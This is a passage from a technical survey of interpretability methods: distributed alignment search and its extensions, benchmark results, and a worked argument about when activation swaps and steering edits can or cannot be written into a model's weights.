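Even Boundless DAS needs a separate search for the right layer and token. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, handed part of this job to a second neural network, called a hypernetwork. It receives a description such as "the country of a city", along with the hidden states from the base and source runs. It then chooses which tokens to pair up and which subspace to swap, within a layer that the researcher has chosen. To get the subspace, it computes a vector v and reflects a shared matrix R′ through it:

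R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)).

The reflection keeps the directions orthonormal. Ordinary DAS uses the same learned R for every pair of inputs, but here R can change with the pair, as the inserted value does.

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing others. Suppose the base prompt asks what Albert Einstein studied and the source prompt mentions Marie Curie. Swapping the field of study should change "physics" to "chemistry", while swapping the year of birth should leave "physics" alone. On Llama 3 8B, HyperDAS averaged 84.7 across five kinds of entity, compared with 76.0 for MDAS, a version of DAS that intervenes at a fixed token and is trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others. In one comparison, HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS.

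A method this flexible can also score well without finding the right subspace. If the hypernetwork has access to which attribute is queried in the base prompt, it can learn to intervene only when that is the attribute to be swapped. Sun and colleagues therefore withheld this information and penalised the hypernetwork for spreading one source token over many base tokens. Without the penalty, it scored about 94% with blended activations, but the solution failed once each source token had to match a single base token. Even the final version often took an attribute from the last token of a name and inserted it at the token before, although one might expect a model to keep the attribute in the same place in both runs.

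*PLOT* first narrows down the likely sites without gradient descent, then runs DAS only on those sites. On a multiple-choice task, this reached an accuracy of 0.875 in about 25 minutes, roughly 20 times faster than a full DAS search. The full search was still the most accurate of the methods compared.

### Results on a common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared DAS with other ways of choosing what to swap. One alternative learns a mask that selects individual neurons. Another applies such a mask to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that re-describes each activation in terms of a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The simplest swaps the whole vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average IIA across layers, with the best layer in parentheses, was (in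 %):

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Continent of a city (RAVEL) | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city (RAVEL) | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carried one in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

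Mueller and colleagues weren't surprised that DAS led, since it is the only one of these methods that learns its directions from the high-level model. But the masks that select neurons are also learned from that model, so DAS's lead over them is some evidence that directions are better units than neurons. The advantage disappears when the task is only to transfer the answer. Swapping the whole vector does this perfectly in Llama's best layer, because nothing from the base input needs to be kept.

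DAS fails most clearly on the carried one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, the swap removes the carry and the answer should change from 42 to 32. On Gemma 2, DAS scored only 31%, which was no better than chance, and the Llama result was weak. These models may not use a carry variable, or they may represent it in a way that no set of directions can capture.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) later applied Boundless DAS to the carry in four-digit problems, in two versions of a model, and did no better. The learned subspaces took up about half of the activation's dimensions, yet swapping them gave the exact expected answer in only 1.6% of new problems for one version and 12.5% for the other. Scores were similarly poor on the problems used for tuning, so this was not just a failure to generalise.

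Two extensions have beaten standard DAS on parts of the benchmark. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe a competition in which one team added non-linear functions to DAS during training. On Llama, the simpler of the team's two versions raised the average from 75% to 84% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries. On the carry, it scored 53%, against 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues want more controls before anyone treats these gains as better explanations, because a flexible enough mapping can find features that the model doesn't contain. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) groups activations by their local geometry, without supervised directions, and selects among the resulting components. This method beat selecting neurons in five of six RAVEL comparisons.

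### DAS in 2026

Researchers still use DAS largely in its original form. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains a separate low-dimensional swap at every layer and word position, using minimally different sentence pairs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses DAS to study how Llama adds when reasoning about cyclic concepts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses learned boundaries to look for the subspaces behind a model's choice of pronouns.

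DAS is still limited in practice because someone has to write down a complete high-level model of the algorithm before DAS can test it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) relaxes this requirement by specifying only how the probabilities of a set of answers should depend on a variable, but it still uses interchange interventions to validate the subspace.

Controls have also become stricter. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), which studies how language models track different contexts in a discourse, uses only linear subspaces, because unrestricted mappings can align any network with any algorithm. It also measures the effect of swapping a random subspace and how much of the effect comes from information that leaks through the swap, and credits the learned subspace only with what it adds beyond these baselines.

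## Why can no single weight change reproduce these swaps?

A network with edited weights still takes one input at a time. For each base input b, it returns one output, f(b; θ′), where θ′ stands for the new parameters. The output of a swap depends on both b and the source input s. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024), which uses swaps to study how language models learn a task from examples in the prompt, writes the intervention as IntInv(M, x, x′, Z), a function of the model M, the base x, the source x′ and the activations Z that the swap replaces. Since f(b; θ′) doesn't take the source as an input, its output can't change when only the source changes.

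### The argument from the definitions

Split the network at the site. The lower part computes the activation h(b). The rest, g, computes the output from h(b) and from anything else about b that reaches the output by another route:

f(b; θ) = g(h(b), b).

In the addition network, h(b) is the sum of the first two numbers, and g adds the third. A swap changes only the first argument of g, so the network outputs g(h(s), b).

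Now suppose that some set of weights θ′ reproduces every swap. Then, for every base b and source s,

f(b; θ′) = g(h(s), b).

The left side doesn't contain s, so all sources must give the same result on a given base. If two sources give different results on even one base, θ′ can't exist.

The base can also be its own source. Setting s = b turns the right side into g(h(b), b), which is the original output f(b; θ), so the edited network would have to compute the original function on every input. Substituting this back into the equation gives g(h(s), b) = f(b; θ) for every pair. A single weight change can therefore reproduce all the swaps only if no swap changes the output, and in that case the original weights already reproduce them.

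The addition network shows the conflict in numbers. Each entry below is the output of a swap at S, which is the source's first two numbers plus the base's third:

| Source | Base (1, 2, 3) | Base (4, 5, 6) | Base (0, 1, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| (0, 1, 7) | 4 | 7 | 8 |

For the base (1, 2, 3), the swap should give 12 with the source (4, 5, 6) and 4 with the source (0, 1, 7). An edited network returns only one number for (1, 2, 3). If it returns 12, it is wrong by 8 for the second source, and if it returns 8, it is wrong by 4 for both. The diagonal entries, 6, 15 and 8, come from swapping an input with itself, so they equal the network's ordinary answers. *Causal Abstraction* notes that IIA on such swaps alone is ordinary accuracy. A static weight edit gives only one row of answers, so it could match the whole table only if all the rows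 were the same.

The size of the edit doesn't matter. A bias change, a low-rank adapter, full fine-tuning and even a larger network trained from scratch all produce some function of b, without any information about the source.

The proof rules out an exact match, but a static edit can still agree with many swaps, especially when there are few possible answers. *Causal Abstraction* includes a hand-built network for the task of comparing two pairs of objects, with three possible shapes in each of the four positions. This makes 3⁴ = 81 inputs and 81² = 6,561 swaps of the first equality check, and the network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. A static edit gives only one answer per base input, whatever the source. The first pair matches in a third of the sources, so for any base, one answer is right for two-thirds of the sources and the opposite answer is right for the rest. The best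 possible static edit therefore gets 4,374 of the 6,561 swaps right. It could do this by ignoring the first pair and answering "true" when the second pair differs and "false" when it matches. Even without an edit, the network gets 3,645 right.

An agreement of 67% may look good, so a comparison between swaps and weight edits has to test several sources with different effects on each base. It also helps to choose pairs in which the swap should have a visible effect. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* requires the expected answer after a swap to differ from the original one. For example, it pairs a source whose labels are "true" and "false" with a base whose labels are "cat" and "dog".

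### What one fixed source allows

If the source never changes, its activation is a constant, and weights can store a constant. To reproduce every swap from (4, 5, 6) in the addition network, set the weights from x1 and x2 to S to zero and set the bias on S to 9. The edited network computes

S = 9

y = 9 + x3,

which gives 12, 15 and 16 on the three bases, the whole second row of the table. Changing the bias alone wouldn't be enough. A bias of 6 gives the right answer on (1, 2, 3), since 3 + 6 = 9, but on (4, 5, 6) it makes S equal to 15 and the output 21. The zero weights are needed to remove the base's own sum before the bias supplies the source's.

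The same construction works for a swap of selected directions at the output of a linear layer. Let the layer compute h = Wz + c, where z is the vector that enters it. With the swapped directions as the rows of R, the swap formula from DAS rearranges to

h′ = (I − RᵀR) h(b) + RᵀR h(s).

Here I is the identity matrix. The matrix RᵀR keeps the part of a vector that lies in the swapped directions, and I − RᵀR keeps the remainder. Substituting h(b) = Wz + c and collecting terms gives a new linear layer, W′z + c′, with

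W′ = (I − RᵀR)W

c′ = (I − RᵀR)c + RᵀR h(s).

The new matrix removes the base's contribution in the swapped directions, and the new bias adds the source's values there. The change to the matrix, −RᵀRW, has rank at most the number of directions swapped. If R covers the whole activation, then W′ = 0 and c′ = h(s), as with the addition network's S.

In the rotated addition network, the swapped direction is (1, 1)/√2. The formula removes x1 and x2 from both neurons and keeps x3. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, both biases become 9/√2, so

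h1 = (9 + x3)/√2

h2 = (9 − x3)/√2.

The output √2 · h1 is again 9 + x3.

This is an exact match, but only for that source. Given (7, 0, 1), the edited network outputs 10 instead of 8, because it can no longer add the first two numbers.

### One edit for each source value

The matrix W′ is the same for every source. Only the bias c′ contains h(s), and for two sources s and t the required biases differ by

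RᵀR(h(s) − h(t)).

This difference is zero only if the two sources have the same value in the swapped directions. In the addition network, the source (4, 5, 6) requires a bias of 9 and (0, 1, 7) requires a bias of 1. The source (7, 2, 0) also requires a bias of 9, because its first two numbers add up to 9, so it can use the same edit as (4, 5, 6). If all inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible sources and a million pairs of base and source, but only 19 possible sums of the first two numbers. So 19 weight edits can reproduce every swap, provided that someone chooses the right edit for each source.

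A swap thus corresponds to a family of weight edits, one for each source. Geiger and colleagues define swaps similarly in the paper that introduced DAS. They fix the source inputs to get a new model, which can then run on any base. If the swap replaces only selected directions, the site's activation in the new model still depends partly on the base, which is why W′ isn't zero.

So for each source there may be an edit that works for all bases, but no single edit works for all bases and all sources unless the swaps do nothing. The edited weights also can't switch from one source's edit to another's. Someone has to run the new source through the original network to find h(s), and then install the matching bias.

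Xu and colleagues' general formula for edited layers covers each member of this family, but it covers the whole family only if ΔW or Δc can vary with the source.

### Why even a fixed source may not fold into a transformer

The construction above works only if the site has its own linear layer, that layer has a bias, and the model uses it once per input. Transformers often meet none of these conditions.

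One problem is that every position uses the same weights. In the prompt "The capital of Germany is", a swap might replace the activation at "Germany" with the one for "France". A weight edit that replaced a layer's output with the "France" vector would also do so at "The", "capital", "of" and "is". If the edit could overwrite the entire residual stream, later layers would receive the same vector at every position and lose everything about the prompt except its length. The edit would also affect every word the model then generated, whereas a single swap in the prompt is made at only one position.

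An edit can respond more strongly to some tokens than to others, as ROME's does, but making it exact at one token usually makes it wrong elsewhere. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out this trade-off for a related problem. They removed part of a prompt and asked what change to the MLP's weights would give the same output without it. Let a be the vector that enters the MLP at some token when the context is missing, and a_C the vector with the context present. In a simplified block without skip connections (the routes by which a layer's input is added to its output), the smallest exact change to the MLP's first matrix is

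ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ/‖a‖².

Multiplying W + ΔW by a gives W a_C, the output the context would have produced. But at another token, with vector a′, the same ΔW adds W(a_C − a) multiplied by aᵀa′/‖a‖², which generally differs from the effect the context would have had there.

The patch is exact when the researchers recompute it for each token. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the patched and original networks matched to about one part in a million. Dherin and colleagues take this dependence on the token as a sign that one fixed update can't represent a context exactly in general, although they don't prove it. They also used least squares to fit a single "thought patch" to as many as 100 tokens at once. In a one-layer transformer trained on the same task, the patch's error on new tokens approached its error on the tokens used for fitting. The fixed patch is therefore a good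 approximation on a simple task, but it isn't exact.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the exact patches to any token and any block in transformers that normalise vectors before each layer, but it still needs to update the biases. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues removed that requirement in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) and tested their patches on Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. With 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model without the prompt chose the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. With a less precise 16-bit format, the two agreed on 87.5% of tokens, or 100% with a more numerically stable patch. But the method required computing new weights for every token generated, which is much closer to a new edit for each pair than to one edit for all bases.

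The residual stream raises another difficulty. The old vector passes through each block with a coefficient of exactly 1, and no weight controls that coefficient. To overwrite the stream, a layer has to output the negative of the old vector plus the new value. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* proves a version of this limit for a simplified block,

x + W₂F(x),

where F(x) stands for the MLP's hidden features. If F is fixed, changing W₂ can reweight the features but always leaves the x term as it was.

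Suppose x is a single number, F is a ReLU, and the block should output 9 for every x. With an adjustable weight α and bias c, the block computes x + α ReLU(x) + c. For negative x the ReLU gives zero, so c must be 10 when x = −1 and 11 when x = −2, and no single c works. Adding a second feature, ReLU(−x), would solve this, because ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) = −x, which cancels x. Whether the MLP can cancel the old vector therefore depends on which features it can compute. In practice, there is a lot to cancel. In a Llama model that the paper examined, the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the whole block's output, so much of what a swap would have to overwrite comes from outside the MLP.

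Normalisation makes exact cancellation even harder. Most current language models rescale a vector to a standard size before it enters an attention layer or MLP, often with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the stream vectors v and 2v are identical after this step. An MLP that reads only the normalised vector therefore gives the same output for both. To overwrite them, it would have to subtract v in one case and 2v in the other, which no change to its weights can achieve, however many features it has.

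Editing the layers that read the stream after the site doesn't work either, because they receive normalised vectors, so a constant in the stream doesn't reach them as a constant. If a swap sets one coordinate to 9 and the base's other coordinate is 3, RMSNorm turns the 9 into about 1.34. If the other coordinate is 12, it turns the 9 into about 0.85. A fixed bias can't supply both values. Intermediate layers may also write new information in the swapped directions, and a later layer edited to ignore those directions would lose that information too.

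Finally, the models may have no biases to edit. A linear layer without a bias has to produce a constant shift from its input z, using a weight change ΔW that adds ΔWz to the output. Some ΔW can give any desired shift for one non-zero z, but it gives twice that shift for 2z, so it can't give the same shift for all inputs unless they share some constant component. Adding a bias to the architecture easily solves this if the site is directly at the layer's output. In Gemma, though, the MLP's output goes through another RMSNorm and a learned scaling vector before it joins the residual stream. Goldwaser and colleagues got the required shift by changing the scaling vector, which meant dividing each coordinate of the shift by the matching coordinate of the MLP's output. The resulting change depends on the current token and becomes unstable when an output coordinate is near zero.

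These obstacles rule out the simple construction, but weight changes spread over many layers might still reproduce or approximate some fixed-source swaps in some transformers. The argument about two different sources is stronger because it doesn't depend on the architecture.

### Where the argument stops applying

The argument assumes that the edited network sees only the base. If the source is also part of the prompt, the input is the pair (b, s), and fixed weights can in principle compute a different answer for each pair. An addition network with six inputs, three from the base and three from the source, shows how:

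S = s1 + s2

y = S + b3.

The weights from b1 and b2 to S are zero. On the base (1, 2, 3), this network gives 12 when the source is (4, 5, 6) and 4 when the source is (0, 1, 7), with the same weights in both runs.

In a left-to-right transformer, the source text would have to come first so that attention could carry information from it to the base. Its activations would then be the same as in a separate run. Edited weights could copy the activation at the source's site to the base's site. They would also have to stop the base's other tokens from attending to the source, since an ordinary swap inserts only one activation. The argument does not show that this is impossible, or that training would find such weights.

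A second network could also take the source as input and generate the first network's weights, for instance by outputting a bias of 9 for (4, 5, 6) and 1 for (0, 1, 7). The combined system could reproduce every swap in the addition network. But this isn't a static edit, because the second network selects a member of the family based on the source, so the first network's weights change with the source.

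Whether a weight change can pass a test also depends on how the test pairs inputs. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark fixes the counterfactual inputs for each instance in advance, so that everyone evaluates methods on the same pairs. If a test uses only one source for each base, the base determines the source, and the required output is a function of b. Some network could then match every swap in the test, if only by memorising the answers. In the addition network, suppose the source for (1, 2, 3) is always (4, 5, 6). The required answer is then always 12, so a weight edit that produces 12 passes. The edit fails if the test adds (0, 1, 7) as a second source for the same base, because that swap requires a different answer.

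The argument also does not cover activation edits that use only the base input, such as adding a fixed vector to h(b), because these edits need no information from a second input.

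## Which hidden-state edits can be written into the weights, and what is lost?

Folding an activation edit into the weights means finding a parameter change that produces the same activations without intervening during the run. Whether such a change exists depends mostly on what determines the new value at the edited site. Let h be the value the network computes at that site on the base input.

| New value at the site | What the choice depends on | Static weight edit |
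|---|---|---|
| h + v, with v fixed | the current activation | exact: change a bias |
| Ah + v, with A and v fixed | the current activation | exact: change a matrix and a bias |
| a curved function of h | the current activation | approximate |
| h(s), where a rule turns each base into its source | the base input | sometimes exact, usually approximate |
| h(s), where the experimenter picks any source | base and source | none, unless the swaps do nothing |

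We use "exact" here on the assumption that the site is the output of a linear layer with a bias and the edit is the same at every token.

### A fixed vector becomes a bias

A steering vector v is the simplest edit to write into the weights. Xu and colleagues write the steered output of a layer as Wz + c + mv, where z is the layer's input and m sets the strength. Since mv is the same for every input, replacing the bias c with c + mv has an identical effect, however large m is. If an MLP's output is added directly to the residual stream, adding mv to the MLP's final bias also adds it to the stream. But the bias acts at every token, so it can't reproduce steering at, for example, only the last token of the prompt.

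A common way to compute v is to take the average activation on one set of prompts and subtract the average on a contrasting set. With one prompt in each set, v is h(s) − h(b), which is the shift that a swap makes for that pair. In the addition network, the source (4, 5, 6) and the base (1, 2, 3) give v = 9 − 3 = 6. Adding 6 to S on (1, 2, 3) gives the output 12, as the swap does. On (0, 1, 7), however, adding 6 changes S from 1 to 7 and gives 14, while the swap replaces S with 9 and gives 16.

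### A linear function of the activation becomes a matrix

An edit can also rescale the activation or remove part of it. If h = Wz + c, then

Ah + v = (AW)z + (Ac + v),

which is another linear layer. Doubling S in the addition network, for example, is the same as doubling the weights from x1 and x2. Removing a direction r of length 1 uses A = I − rrᵀ. In the rotated addition network, removing (1, 1)/√2 deletes the sum and keeps x3, so the output for (1, 2, 3) is 3. The folded weights simply ignore x1 and x2.

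*WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) shows that when a non-linear step such as normalisation produces the activation h, one can change the layers that read h instead. If the edit replaces h with Ah + v and the next layer computes Uh + d, that layer's new matrix is UA and its new bias is Uv + d. If the next layer is an attention layer, its query, key and value matrices all need this change.

The same algebra covers a method that comes directly from distributed alignment search. A distributed swap replaces h with h + Rᵀ(R h(s) − Rh). *ReFT* (2024) turns this into a fine-tuning method, LoReFT, by putting a learned function of the current activation where R h(s) was:

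h + Rᵀ(Lh + k − Rh).

(The paper writes W and b for L and k, but here W is a layer's weights and b is the base.) The language model's own weights stay frozen, and gradient descent learns R, L and k from examples of the desired answers. Collecting the terms gives

(I + Rᵀ(L − R))h + Rᵀk,

so LoReFT is a matrix edit with A = I + Rᵀ(L − R) and v = Rᵀk. With S as the site and R = 1, the new sum is LS + k. Setting L = 0 and k = 9 reproduces every swap from the source (4, 5, 6). No setting gives 9 for that source and 1 for (0, 1, 7), because the formula no longer contains a source.

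As used in practice, LoReFT doesn't fold into the weights, for two reasons. First, it edits the residual stream, and the skip path has no weight matrix to change. Zhu and Khalili run into the same limit with their edits. Second, LoReFT edits only the first few and last few tokens of the prompt, and it can learn a separate R, L and k for each. A folded matrix would apply one edit to all tokens, so it would match LoReFT only if that edit happened to leave the remaining tokens unchanged.

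This restriction seems to matter. *ReFT* reports that LoReFT on LLaMA-7B averaged 80.2% accuracy on eight commonsense tasks, against 74.7% for LoRA, with about one twenty-seventh as many trained parameters. On four arithmetic tasks where the model writes out its reasoning, LoReFT scored lower than LoRA, 42.6% against 46.9%. *ReFT* suggests that an intervention in the prompt has less effect on longer answers, though it also mentions that the arithmetic tasks are harder.

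### How curved can the edit be?

Many steering methods first train a probe, a classifier that scores an activation for some concept such as truthfulness. They then move the activation in the direction that raises the score fastest, which is the gradient of the score. For a linear probe the gradient is constant, so the edit is a steering vector. Zhu and Khalili use a quadratic probe,

f(h) = hᵀPh + pᵀh + k,

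where P is a symmetric matrix. Its gradient is 2Ph + p, and a step of size α in that direction gives

h + α(2Ph + p) = (I + 2αP)h + αp.

The direction now changes with the activation h, but the edit is still a matrix and a bias. They also prove that this is possible only if the probe f is at most quadratic. If the edit is linear in h apart from a constant, so is the gradient of f, and the second derivatives of f must therefore be constant. For example, if h is a single number and f(h) = h³, a step of 0.1 along the gradient gives h + 0.3h², which no fixed multiplier and constant can match for every h.

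Their experiments also measured the loss from replacing a matrix with a constant. They steered one attention head of Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The score was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The quadratic probe scored 20.4%. Freezing this probe's direction at its average over the training data lowered the score to 13.5%, about the same as for a linear probe (13.3%).

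So the variation accounted for the effect, at least for this probe. The practical gain is smaller than it looks, because the ordinary difference between average activations, also a constant, scored 18.8%. The quadratic probe also raised the model's prediction error on ordinary text more than the linear probe did (a cross-entropy of 2.41 against 2.13).

### When the base determines the source

An edit that takes its value from a second input, the source, can still be written into the weights if a rule determines the source from the base input. For a sentence about Mary and John, the source might always be the same sentence with the repeated name replaced by the other name. Each base then has exactly one source, so the argument against a single weight change doesn't apply. The new weights must compute the source's activation from the base alone.

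In the addition network this can be easy or impossible, depending on the rule:

| Rule that makes the source from the base | Value needed at S | Static edit |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to x1 | S + 3 | raise the bias by 3 |
| Double x1 and x2 | 2S | double both weights |
| Set x1 to 0 | x2 | set the x1-to-S weight to 0 |
| Square x1 | x1² + x2 | none that is exact |

For the last rule, the best straight-line fit over the digits 0 to 9 replaces x1² with 9x1 − 12. It is off by 12 when x1 is 0 or 9, and by 8 when x1 is 4 or 5.

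A matrix can also reproduce some swaps that adding a constant vector cannot reproduce at all. Suppose a site in a language model held +1 when Mary was the repeated name and −1 when John was. Under the name-changing rule, the source's value is always the negative of the base's. The swap shifts the activation by −2 for half of the sentences and +2 for the rest. The average shift is zero, so adding it as a steering vector has no effect, but multiplying the activation by −1 reproduces every swap.

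In a real model one would have to fit the edit, by choosing A and v to minimise

Σ ‖A h(b) + v − h(s)‖²

over many pairs of base and source. If A is held at the identity, the best v is the average of h(s) − h(b), which is again the usual steering vector. The remaining error shows how much of the swap the fixed edit misses, at least at the site itself. If the rule allowed any of a hundred replacement names, each base would have a hundred sources, and no fit could remove the conflict between them.

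### Turning a prompt into a weight change

Research on prompts provides the largest tests of this middle case. For example, the source might be an instruction followed by a French word, and the base the French word alone. As long as the instruction stays the same, each base has one source. The aim is to find weights that make the model treat the word alone as if the instruction were there. Dherin and colleagues measure the change that a context makes to an activation, and they compare it with the counterfactual interventions of Vig and colleagues. But their task is broader than an ordinary swap, because the edit has to reproduce the context's effect at every remaining token.

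Take one token first. Let a be the vector that enters the MLP without the context, and δ the change that the context makes to it. With the context, the MLP's first matrix computes W(a + δ). Without it, a changed matrix W + M has to give the same result:

(W + M)a = W(a + δ), so Ma = Wδ.

This constrains only what M does to the single vector a, so many matrices satisfy it. Dherin and colleagues pick the smallest, measured by the sum of the squared entries. Any part of M that acts on directions perpendicular to a makes M larger without helping, so the smallest M responds only to a and has the form λaᵀ for some vector λ. Substituting this gives λ‖a‖² = Wδ, and therefore

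M = Wδaᵀ/‖a‖².

This matrix has rank one, and both δ and a belong to one particular token.

For any vector q with qᵀa ≠ 0, the rank-one matrix Wδqᵀ/(qᵀa) also turns a into Wδ. ROME's edit has this form, with q chosen to change the layer's outputs on ordinary text as little as possible rather than to keep the matrix small.

In a block with a skip connection, the vector a also reaches the output without passing through the MLP. The matrix patch doesn't affect this path, so the output is still short by δ. Dherin and colleagues correct this by adding δ to the block's last bias. The exact patch is therefore a rank-one matrix edit plus a steering vector, and both change from token to token.

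One kind of attention does allow a single matrix for all tokens. In linear attention, which leaves out the usual softmax step, the context adds

Σ (kⱼᵀq)vⱼ = (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q

to a token with query q, where kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value vectors of the context's tokens. The matrix in brackets depends only on the context. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (2024) argues that the layer's existing weights generally can't absorb this matrix, although they might in very specific circumstances, and adds new bias terms to hold it. With softmax, the coefficients depend on q in a non-linear way, so the context's effect no longer reduces to one matrix.

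Dherin and colleagues also describe the sequence of patches from adding context tokens one at a time as a form of gradient descent, though they concede that one can write any sequence of added updates this way. Better evidence comes from their comparison with real fine-tuning on the same examples. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the test error fell similarly with both methods, and the two sets of updates pointed in similar directions. Even if the patches resemble gradient descent, the patched network is a second computation with the same output, and the original model's weights don't change when it reads a prompt.

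### Averaging the patches

To replace a prompt with one stored edit, someone has to merge the token patches. A case with three tokens and two dimensions shows what that costs. Let W be the identity, and suppose the context changes only the second coordinate:

| Vector a without context | Context adds | First token's exact patch adds | Best single patch adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
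| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| (0, 2) | 3 | 0 | 2.67 |

The exact patch for the first token is wrong for the other two. The single patch that minimises the squared error is only approximately right for each of the three.

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) applies this fit to a language model. Its "thought matrix" is the M that minimises Σ‖Maᵢ − Wδᵢ‖² over a set of tokens.

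M = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

The matching "thought vector" is the average of the δᵢ, so the standard recipe for a steering vector gives the least-squares solution to a definite problem. The inverse exists only if the vectors aᵢ span the whole space. With fewer tokens than dimensions, a matrix can often fit all the tokens exactly, but an exact fit is little evidence of how the matrix will act on new ones.

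In practice, they run each example with and without the instruction and compare the attention outputs. They work through the layers in order, rerunning the patched model at each layer to measure the remaining gap. Gemma 3 1B, the model they use, has no bias at the MLP's output, so they fit the thought vector into the MLP's last matrix instead.

| Task | Measure | With the prompt (%) | Fixed weights, no prompt (%) |
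|---|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | accuracy | 100 | 100 |
| French to English, single words | similarity | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish to English, single words | similarity | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Country to capital | exact match | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up one of 32 invented entries | accuracy | 100 | 91 |

The losses on translation and on capitals aren't directly comparable. The paper's table labels the translation scores as accuracy, but according to its appendix they measure how similar the answer is to the right word, as judged by a BERT model, which is less strict than exact match. The capitals patch was also made from five examples, while the translation patches were made from ten. The table gives no score for the unpatched model without a prompt, so it is hard to know how much of the 92.7 is due to the patch. The perfect arithmetic score is the best result from ten training steps,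 each tested on 20 problems.

On a task of rewriting toxic sentences, the patch removed toxicity as well as the prompt did (6.2% of outputs against 6.7%) but preserved meaning less well (a similarity score of 62.2 against 68.1).

The clearest loss from a fixed patch was in accuracy on new phrasings of questions about the invented entries. With 32 entries, accuracy was 91% when the test questions used the same phrasings as the examples behind the patch, and 42.7% when they used new ones. With one or two entries, it was 100% in both cases. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on the form of the prompts. None of these tests measures how a patched model responds to an unrelated prompt, where the patch is still active.

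A new instruction also needs a new patch. The French and Spanish patches were each computed from runs that included the corresponding instruction. So if the instruction counts as the second input, the result is again a family of weight edits, one for each value of that input.

### Do the equivalence results reach swaps?

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that small weight updates and small steering edits to activations have nearly the same effect on an MLP. Suppose a layer computes wh, with weight w = 2 and activation h = 3. Raising w by 0.01 raises the result by 0.03, and so does raising h by 0.015. When h is 6, the same weight change raises the result by 0.06, and h has to rise by 0.03 to match it. The matching activation edit therefore depends on the current activation.

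In the gated MLPs of most current models, two matrices read h. The layer passes one matrix's output through a non-linear function and multiplies the result by the other's output. For small changes, an activation shift Δh matches changes to those two matrices if it alters both outputs in the same way as the weight changes do. A third matrix produces the MLP's output, and changing it adds a term that no shift made before the MLP can match. The paper therefore recommends steering after the whole block. Steering there came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy, on average across tasks and models, while training 0.04% as many parameters.

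The match holds only to first order, so it ignores products of small changes. If both factors in a product are 3 and each rises by 0.1, the first-order estimate is 9.6 and the true value is 9.61. If each rises by 6, as S does when a swap replaces 3 with 9, the estimate is 45 and the true value is 81.

When edits are larger, steering and weight changes also have different kinds of effects. Suppose a block outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is the MLP's contribution. Linear steering after the block transforms the whole sum, while changing the MLP's last matrix affects only F(x). Getting 2x + 3F(x) generally requires both a weight change that multiplies F(x) by 1.5 and a steering step that then doubles the sum. Training the two together improved on either alone by up to 3.8%, as long as a constraint kept them from learning the same directions.

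None of this extends to a swap between two freely chosen inputs. The paper's theoretical target is the difference between the hidden states of a fine-tuned model and the original on the same input, which amounts to patching between models, with no second input. A swap instead adds the shift h(s) − h(b), where s is the source input and b is the base input. The main obstacle is that this shift depends on s, and a static weight change can't adjust when the source changes, however small the shift is.

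The second claim is that Xu and colleagues' formula, (W + m₁ΔW)z + (c + m₂Δc), covers steering vectors as well as fine-tuning and LoRA. They found that the three methods respond similarly to the multipliers m₁ and m₂ in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the strength increased, the models' preference for the target concept rose steadily and then levelled off, while the text became less coherent and less relevant.

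The multipliers can express some swaps. In the addition network, if ΔW cancels the weights from x1 and x2, Δc is 1, and m₁ stays at 1, then setting m₂ to 9 reproduces the swap from (4, 5, 6), and setting it to 1 reproduces the swap from (0, 1, 7). The same method works for any swap of a single direction at a linear layer. But the second input then enters through m₂, which someone has to reset whenever the source value changes.

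### Changing the weights so that swaps work

Interchange intervention training (IIT) combines a weight change with swaps in a different way. The method comes from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, and it trains the network so that swaps at a chosen site give the outputs that a high-level model predicts. DAS uses a similar loss but leaves the network alone and looks for the right directions. In IIT the researcher chooses the site in advance, and gradient descent adjusts the weights:

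L(θ) = Σ −log p(target for b and s | base b, with the site set to h(s); θ).

Usually the researcher adds the ordinary training loss so that the network still gives correct answers without swaps. Because θ determines both the saved value h(s) and how later layers use it, training can change the layers both before and after the site.

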